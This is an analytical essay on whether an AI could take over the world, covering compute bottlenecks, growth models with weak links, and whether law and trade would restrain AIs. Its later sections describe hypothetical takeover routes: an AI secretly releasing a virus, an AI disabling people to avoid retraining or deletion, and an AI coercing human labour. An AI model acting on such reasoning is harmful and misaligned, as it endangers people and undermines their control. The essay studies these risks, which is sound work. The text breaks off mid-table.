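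### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use chips. The calculation so far has included only the thinking. If a company added a million AI researchers but no new hardware for experiments, most of them might end up waiting for results.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. A company that keeps its costs down will use more computing power per researcher, and σ is the percentage increase. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for combining two inputs with a constant σ:

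F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and equal starting amounts, and thinking increases 1,000-fold while computing power stays the same. If σ = 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. As σ approaches 1, the increase approaches 32-fold. If σ = 0.5, research effort not quite doubles, and more thinking alone cannot take it past double.

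The condition for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu get the condition already given, that λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, thinking counts for less, and (1−γ)λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

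Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If one easily replaces the other, the companies should have moved heavily towards computing power. So they plotted computing power per employee against wages relative to the price of computing power, both in logarithms, and took the slope as σ. They got headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and figures for training and chip rental from the research group Epoch AI. For wages they used company accounts where they could, and otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

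Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes. They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the best current models. That number is the company's research computing power divided by the amount needed to train such a model. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

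The estimates conflict because, relative to wages, calculations became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. As the price of calculations fell, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing, as one would expect if computing could easily replace researchers. But the best models grew faster than the price of calculations fell, so experiments close to their size became more expensive. The share of money spent on these experiments rose despite their higher price, as one would expect if researchers could not easily replace them.

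The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, a press report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but the condition for an explosion changes at 1, which lies between them. On the other hand, if raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of frontier models to the regression should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely.

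How far AI can speed up its own research depends heavily on what can be learned from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They add that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, because each one needs less computing power. This holds only if the experiments stay the same size. Better algorithms also raise the effective size of frontier models, and Whitfill and Wu show that the two effects cancel out if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. In their model, AI systems doing research could overcome the computing bottleneck only by continually getting better at predicting large results from small tests. They might do so, but nobody has measured how much better than people they would be at this.

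A bottleneck that rules out an explosion can still allow a large burst of progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30 times. Each month would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before, until ideas became harder to find.

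### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

These models measure thinking in a single unit, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates making existing AI researchers cheaper to run from making them able to do new things.

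The model divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI can do while the rest need people. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power yields on the tasks AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own return:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. In this model, σ describes how easily work on one research task makes up for a lack of work on another, not the trade-off between thinking and experiments that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

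A software intelligence explosion happens if and only if both returns are above 1, and in the long run the smaller one sets the rate of acceleration. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it and cannot run more AI researchers.

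Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by comparing two growth rates. At a fixed level of performance, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

For capability, Tadepalli used the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With σ set at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45. However,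 the 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4.

To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different values for each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, only the return for capability was above 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of all runs.

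The 49% is the share of runs that produced an explosion when inputs were drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 log units a year. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

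The lowest of these estimates comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grew as models got bigger. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of size. If that is typical, much of what looks like software progress depends on a growing supply of chips and would slow down if hardware were fixed.

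Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it can't be used to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. A serious shortage of experiments would make an explosion less likely than 49%. But an explosion might also be more likely than that, because the model always leaves some tasks to people and treats AI with better research judgement than any person as just a more efficient worker.

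### Other estimates of the returns

Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates of r. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made one at Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's report. Ege Erdil and colleagues made another from the history of chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made two more in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI.

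| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | AI software as a whole | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
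| Tadepalli, 2026 | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Eth and Davidson's range is the most favourable to an explosion, partly because they adjusted it by judgement. Their starting figures mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model. They thought that improvements after training might double r, and that gains that let AI do new things might double it again.

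Measuring research effort is also a problem for all the estimates. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers on language as one measure, which leaves out help from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Their alternative measure combined the growth of staff and computing power at OpenAI since late 2022. Research inputs by this measure grew at about 1.15 a year in logarithms and software efficiency at about 1.1, so r is just below 1. But this measure leaves out university research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

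All of these estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill asked what would happen if that growth stopped. They took σ to be 1 and estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Under those assumptions, r is a third as large. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of their estimates end up below 1. The same correction would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.3 to 1.3. So with fixed hardware and σ at 1, only the most favourable estimates still predict an explosion.

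Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own figures. Jones's equation described economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and they doubt that it holds when research effort grows a thousandfold. The equation also sets no hard limit on how much work people or machines can do in parallel. As they put it, infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. They recommend direct tests, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing their progress. We would learn more about the bottleneck from such a test than from another attempt to infer it from company accounts.

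Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They trace every route by which better algorithms lead to further improvements. For example, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of the steps along each route, then add the results. If the total is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. On their rough figures, the total reaches 1 only if each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared.

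On this evidence, AI was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, but the feedback was getting stronger. This is consistent with Tadepalli's result, because that result concerns where the process leads as AI takes over more tasks. In a note explaining the work for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

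### Faster progress and a decisive lead

A high r would not by itself show that AI was becoming powerful enough to take over the world. Ord points out that models in which A measures efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming smarter. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve rapidly at optimising AI research without improving much at other valuable work. An AI with very good algorithms for training neural networks would still have to learn how to win a war or run a supply chain.

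Research might also need physical equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the same equation to technology in general, but split research effort into thinking and physical inputs such as laboratories. They suggest using labour's share of the economy as a guide to how much weight to give thinking. If that share is 60%, a thousandfold increase in thinking with the same laboratories increases research effort 63-fold. That is still a very large increase, but they also mention possible delays of a few years before extra research leads to new technology. Rivals could use those years to catch up.

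These models estimate only how fast AI improves on a fixed stock of hardware, but Hanson's objection mainly concerns those rivals. If all the leading developers have similar chips and methods and reach the threshold together, the explosion gives none of them a decisive lead. Hanson already accepts this kind of global explosion.

An r well below 1 would therefore support Hanson's view more than an r above 1 would weaken it. If software progress fizzles out on fixed hardware, a small project can't outgrow the world by rewriting its own code, unless the early burst is enough. If r is above 1, the project still has to outpace its rivals. The published estimates can't show whether it would, because most of them describe whole fields in which researchers use one another's discoveries. A company working in secret could read what others publish, but if the others became secretive too, it would have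 to make more of the discoveries itself, and its r might be lower than the field's.

Some people expect a lead to matter more once AI does the research. Ho and Whitfill think a software intelligence explosion might concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". One reason, given by Ord, is that when progress speeds up, a rival that stays a few months behind falls further behind in capability.

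## Economic growth models with bottlenecks

A company whose AI kept speeding up its own research would still need power stations, factories, laboratories and customers before better software made it much richer. If those improve slowly, they limit what the software is worth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modelled this limit. They call a task a weak link if production cannot do without it, so that slow progress in it holds back total output. If the economy is full of weak links, a project that becomes brilliant at a few things will not outgrow the rest of the economy. Claim 2, that no single AI could take over the world, requires this.

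The best-known example of a weak link is the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked. Computing is another example. US growth stayed at about 2% a year while computing power became 100 million times cheaper, though Conversable Economist points out that someone in 1970 who knew how far the price would fall might have expected an unrecognisable economy. Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

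### How weak links limit output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as the result of many tasks. In simplified form, their equation is:

Y = Z × [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and Z covers other influences on productivity. σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential, so the scarcest task limits output however much the economy has of everything else.

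Within a single task, a machine can replace a person completely, and firms automate the task as soon as the machine costs no more than the person. The two cost the same at that point, so firms gain nothing from the switch itself. They gain afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than a person would. As an example of how slowly people improve, Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, write much better essays than the graduates of 1950 did.

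Now suppose AI makes some tasks unlimited and free, and nothing else changes. If those tasks used to account for a share s of the value of output, total output is multiplied by:

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

This is easiest to see when σ is 0.5. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, so 1/Y is a sum with one term for each task, like the time needed to make one unit of output by doing the tasks one after another. Cutting a task's time to zero removes its term. If the task took up 2% of the total time, each unit now takes 98% as long, so output is multiplied by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. If it took up 30%, output is multiplied by 1/0.7, an increase of about 43%.

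| Share of output that becomes unlimited and free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so even unlimited free software would make the country only slightly richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of half of all paid work, a rough stand-in for everything people do at a computer. This work accounts for a third of output, and automating it would raise total output by just under a fifth if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. If σ were 1 or more, making a single task unlimited would make output infinite.

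The formula makes the strong assumption that the remaining tasks don't change. If AI took over a third of the economy, the people and equipment it displaced could move to the other two thirds. With σ at 0.5, output would be 1.5 times as large if none moved, but 2.25 times as large if all moved and were as productive as those already there. The formula also leaves out anything AI might invent. To include inventions, Jones and Tonetti needed a model that runs over time, which they estimated from US history.

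### Estimating the model from US data

Jones and Tonetti used official figures for US private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five separate industries. Productivity in private business, after allowing for growth in the workforce and in equipment, rose by 1.2% a year. Official statistics do not record how many tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. On these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

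Jones and Tonetti calculated from this that the productivity of machines had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. They also found that private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept getting better at the old ones.

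They set σ at 0.3. Economists who study how easily machines replace workers across a whole economy almost always find a value below 1, and one review of these studies found an average of 0.3. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes abundant. Data on computers also suggest a low σ. The share of total income going to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

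Bottlenecks affect how much of the economy an AI company could acquire through trade. If AI makes some kinds of thinking abundant, their price falls, and most income goes to whoever supplies the things that are still scarce. A company that sold only the abundant kinds would not come to own everything. But Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, and a company without serious rivals could keep its prices high.

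### Slow and fast paths

In the simulations, some of each year's output funds research, which improves machines. Better machines automate more tasks, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti ran two versions that they regard as extremes.

In the slow version, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the fast version, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means the model stops being realistic.

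These numbers come from the paper's March 2026 version. In slides from May, Jones showed somewhat faster growth on both paths and called the fast one "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Growth on that path now reaches 13% a year, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the date as 2040. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than six years.

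For each path, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5% a year. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the outcome depends on the other inputs. On the slow path, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures alone which future was coming.

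### Objections to the calibration

The estimates of past automation are the shakiest input. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. If firms automated tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, the calculated lead of machines over people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The paper's figure for output in 2060 also fell, from 19% above the constant-growth path in the January version to 13% in March. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation, well below the 87% in the March paper. Part of that difference may come from how one defines automation's contribution, since the switch to machines itself contributes nothing, while later improvement contributes a great deal.

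The choice of σ is also open to dispute. Tadepalli notes that other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test of whether growth eventually explodes when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero:

Φ ≈ [growth of human productivity + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. For private business, the inputs are 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%. With these inputs, Φ is just below 1 if σ is 0.3, 1.3 if σ is 0.5, and about 1.9 if σ is 0.67. At the two higher values of σ, growth would eventually explode even if the economy only continued its past pattern.

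Infinite income would still be a long way off. The paper estimates the time until then as roughly 1/((Φ−1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. Starting from 2% growth, this gives about 170 years for σ = 0.5 and 57 years for σ = 0.67. These are probably underestimates, because for the fast path the formula gives 23 years and the full simulation takes nearly 40. On the slow path, a higher σ therefore changes the eventual outcome much more than it changes the next few decades.

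Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Bayesian Investor expects such systems, together with general-purpose robots, to match human workers at most physical jobs around 2030. Some weak links would remain after that, such as the supply of energy, but few would involve human labour, and σ would no longer matter much. On these assumptions, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040.

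Jones has partial answers. His fast path is meant to show what happens if AI does break with the past. He also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. These examples show how hard the last few tasks can be to automate, but they come mostly from the era of systems built for one job, which Bayesian Investor argues has ended. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the disagreement to how much people think weak links will limit growth.

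Two other assumptions limit what the model can show about takeover. Research in the model uses up ordinary output, so every weak link in the economy slows research too. This leaves out the case that worries people most, in which AI improves rapidly inside a few data centres while everything outside changes slowly. The model also treats all firms as one representative firm, so none can get ahead of the others. It gives some reason to think the whole economy will speed up gradually, but it supports claim 2 only if a project would need most of the economy's tasks in order to pull away from its rivals.

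### Slow adoption

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms use a machine as soon as it becomes the cheaper option. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption usually takes much longer. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work as separate steps, the last of which also takes time. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with adoption slowest where mistakes are dangerous. These delays would add to those in the weak-link model.

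In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people had taken up language models unusually quickly, even in sensitive fields such as medicine, because individuals could start using them without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The group also expects the fastest change inside AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research the day they finish it. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He thinks many weaknesses of current AI, such as needing so much data to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly.

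Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, AI companies may adopt it faster. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold those companies back mainly by limiting the revenue they need to buy more chips.

### Explosive growth without a software explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu disagree with both sides. They worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with Patel, they argued that the economy could grow by more than 30% a year, which would double its size in less than three years.

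They argue that the supply of human workers holds growth back more than anything else. By Erdil's figures, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.3%, so neither can raise output indefinitely without the other. China grew by around 10% a year for long periods mainly by building up capital and adopting new technology, without a huge increase in its workforce. AI would let the workforce and the capital stock grow together, because companies could build more workers.

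But Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a software intelligence explosion could bring this about. Besiroglu says calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at the same time and each change helped the others. Erdil gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried many materials before finding a good filament for the light bulb, and then had to build power stations and run lines to homes, which had no electricity in 1880.

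Patel asked whether AIs might instead build their own robot economy in a desert, growing by 10,000% a year while the rest of the world carried on as usual. Erdil thought this unlikely because AIs would do better inside the existing economy. Chip makers depend on suppliers all over the world, and AI developers learn a lot from having many users. He expected growth rates to vary mostly between countries, depending on how they regulate AI, and eventually to rise in most of the world.

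Like Hanson, Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to be very fast but too widely spread for one project to leave everyone else behind. Hanson's view depends much more on this argument than on Jones's.

Erdil weakened this argument by conceding that the smallest group of industries able to sustain the feedback between AI and production could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably larger than one industrial city. He expected growth to be broad because that would be more efficient, but a government that cared more about getting ahead than about efficiency might choose the narrower route.

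Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. Erdil rejected the forecast of centuries that comes from extrapolating the share of the economy AI has automated so far, a method he associated with Hanson. By November 2026, when he was working at Google DeepMind, his median date for full automation was 2040. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he gave a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put both above 50%.

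Even the more sceptical of these forecasts is hard to reconcile with Hanson's estimate. At a 10% chance of a software explosion, the risk of a takeover by that route is below 1% only if fewer than one in ten such explosions would end in a takeover. At 20%, the fraction must be below one in twenty. Anyone who accepts Erdil's odds needs other reasons for a figure as low as Hanson's, such as small leads between developers or effective restraints on AI.

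Besiroglu's doubts also depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. When Patel asked in 2025 how likely a software explosion would be if human-level AI came in 2027, Besiroglu answered "quite high". The supply of chips would have had little time to grow by then, so most of the progress must have come from software.

### From slow growth to low risk

Slow growth could make a takeover less likely, because people would have more time to study AI systems and an AI might still need human workers. But a dangerous ability might appear long before it had much effect on output. The weak-link formula implies that an AI that could do unlimited software work for free would raise output by about 2%. It could presumably also break into many computer systems, yet someone watching for danger in the growth figures might see nothing unusual.

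*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) quotes Patel's observation that a 2023 AI model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Very little of that improvement can have appeared in economic output, because the world spends so little on proving theorems. This is a problem for Christiano's hope that a four-year doubling of output will give people some warning, because AI might gain a dangerous ability before output grows that fast.

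Weak links also make an economy easier to damage than to improve, as Jones warned. In the model, if a task accounts for 2% of output and σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of the task raises output by 2%, but losing 99% of the supply cuts output by about two thirds. If σ is 0.3, losing 90% halves output. In practice, people would reduce the damage over time by finding substitutes and making repairs, but a sudden attack would give them little time to adjust. Jones's slides mention Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company restricted because of its hacking ability, as a sign that such harms can come quickly.

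Damaging an economy is much easier than taking control of one. But an AI that wanted to get rid of people would first need another way to run power stations, mines and chip factories. As long as these depended on human workers, killing everyone would also cut off the AI's own supplies. These weak links therefore lower the risk, at least of a sudden extinction and while the AI still needs those workers.

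Bottlenecks give less protection against an AI that takes control and keeps people working. In the 2025 interview, Patel relayed Kokotajlo's view that human control depends on when AIs come to have more physical power than people, however they get it. Erdil replied that there was no reason to imagine AIs as a separate economy, since they could gain more by working within ours. Patel pointed out that the Spanish in the Americas and the East India Company in India had also worked within existing economies, relying heavily on local labour, and had still taken over. An AI with enough money or weapons could similarly pay or force people to do the tasks it could not do itself.

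Jones still takes existential risk from AI seriously despite his growth results. His slides list two such risks: people could use AI to design something like a lethal virus, and AIs could become more powerful than we are. He thinks it would be easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion, on safety. If the transformation takes 30 years instead of five, he wants us to use the extra time to prepare. He doesn't expect AI companies to do enough by themselves, because they are racing one another and bear only part of the risk they create. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety.

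## Whether law and trade would restrain AIs with any goals

Weak links protect people only while AIs still need human workers. For protection after that, Hanson relies mainly on law. Since 2009 he has advised people to prefer law to values, meaning they should care less about what future AIs want than about living with them under a law that both sides accept. If he is right, orthogonality matters much less, since law would restrain an AI with strange goals much as it already restrains people who have them.

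### A country to retire in

Hanson wrote this after hearing two groups talk about future robots, and he thought both were worrying about the wrong thing. His students mostly wanted robots that would be weak, stupid and easy to kill. About two dozen experts at a workshop were more willing to accept powerful robots, but most agreed that giving them the right values was very important.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where they could earn good pay for their skills, buy good things cheaply and be protected from robbery and violence. They would hardly look for a country whose inhabitants were short and sickly, or compare countries by how people answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks the same considerations apply to choosing immigrants and robots. In his view, values matter a little, because someone who likes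 empty hiking trails is better off with neighbours who don't hike, but peace and productivity usually matter much more.

As long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be as able as possible, because able partners are worth more. Later, when people have few skills to sell, they will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. A retired person needs the locals to respect her savings, even if they don't share her tastes. Hanson expects the world to be so rich by then that even a minor share of it would pay for a comfortable life. He adds the condition that AIs keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. An AI that broke this law to rob people would weaken its own protection against other AIs.

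Hanson defended the idea again in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He attributed some of the fear of robots to an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. He took war and theft more seriously, but argued that nations have reduced both mainly by getting better at making commitments and watching one another, and only a little through sympathy with distant foreigners. He also noted that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their keep. People, unlike horses, own property, and Hanson thinks modest savings could support many descendants, but that depends on whether AIs would respect people's property.

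### The comparison with organisations

In 2017 Hanson compared AIs with firms, cities and nations. Most of these are more powerful than any one person, and in his view smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world, and small organisations survive alongside large ones. Outsiders restrain these organisations without approving each decision or knowing much about anyone's motives. They can sue a firm that harms them, stop dealing with it, or shut it out of political coalitions. A firm's owners also try to control it, because if they fail they lose their investment and may be sued. Hanson granted that these methods sometimes fail, and that wars, revolutions and thefts still happen.

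Katja Grace says one reason to control powerful organisations by rules instead of values is that rules are easier to check. An inspector can find out, with difficulty, whether a company lets its staff take toilet breaks, but nobody can find out whether its policy on breaks serves human values as well as possible. A very intelligent AI would raise the same problem. People who couldn't follow its plans couldn't use them to work out what it wanted, but they might still be able to tell whether it had kept a simple rule.

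However, the people in an organisation restrain it in ways that law does not. A company that plans a fraud needs accountants, and one of them may refuse or go to the police. No company would gain from a world without people, because its staff and customers would be dead. An organisation run entirely by AIs might lack both restraints. When governments restrained AI companies in 2026, those companies still had human managers who could lose their money or freedom.

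### When robbing people would pay

Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from AIs much more powerful than they are. In the simplest case, one powerful AI faces one person, and it gains by taking the person's property if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the person would produce with it

Once AIs can do every job better and more cheaply, the right-hand side is small, so robbery might start to pay soon after AIs overtake people. But Grace noticed that this calculation leaves out everyone else. Under law, a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is being robbed. The robber must then subtract two more costs:

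value of the property − cost of taking it − expected punishment − loss from the precedent > value of what the person would produce with it

Neither of the added deterrents depends on human nature. To escape punishment, the robbers need those who hold most of the power in society to change sides at the same time. They have to approach possible allies, any of whom might report them, and the plan becomes harder to hide as more join. The precedent is dangerous to the winners because they then belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob its weakest members, and some of them could expect to be robbed next.

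Grace was less sure how much of human law's stability comes from compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack. She suggested looking at how societies treat people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that the law still protects them a good deal, although majorities often steal from minorities under the guise of justice. She had not studied the question closely, so her impression is weak evidence.

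The researcher Matthew Barnett compares what an AI could gain by war with what it could gain by working. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If it tried to seize the world, it might fail and lose everything. A more capable AI would earn higher wages, so greater ability doesn't automatically make war the better choice. Barnett concludes that most AIs with alien goals would do better by trade, except any that valued stealing for its own sake. He also expects AIs to learn human legal traditions and to see, as Grace does, that robbing people would undermine laws the AIs themselves need.

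One critic replied that this depends on what an AI could get away with. Suppose an AI has a contract with people who manage their side of it badly, and it expects to double its wealth if they die of an illness. It might secretly release a virus, even with a 40% chance of being caught. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational enemies should usually prefer a bargain to a war because wars waste resources. But an AI that hopes to attack in secret can't openly offer to refrain in return for payment. Even if it could, the bargain would be extortion, and the AI could soon demand more.

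The critic also pointed out that nearly everyone now wants to fit in with the norms around them, so honest police officers, judges and tax inspectors are fairly easy to find. In a society of AIs that followed rules only when doing so served their goals, the enforcers would need as much monitoring as everyone else.

Barnett answered that an early attack would bring a recession and retaliation, and that a later one would have little point because people would no longer stand in the AIs' way. He compared people in that later period to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone else's plans. This reply works best if people own little that AIs want. In Hanson's future, people would live off their wealth in retirement, so at least at first they would own a great deal, which would give AIs a motive to rob them.

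### Turning one battle into many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) model the choice between war and trade as a game. They consider moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of defeating people but would run a serious risk if they tried. Their goals only partly match human goals, and they can anticipate what people will do.

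Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing other goals can delete or retrain it, and has good reason to. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. If the AI resisted, courts, police and perhaps soldiers would take the company's side. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and to disable people permanently so that they can't strike back. People have the same reason to disable the AI. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these values:

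| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
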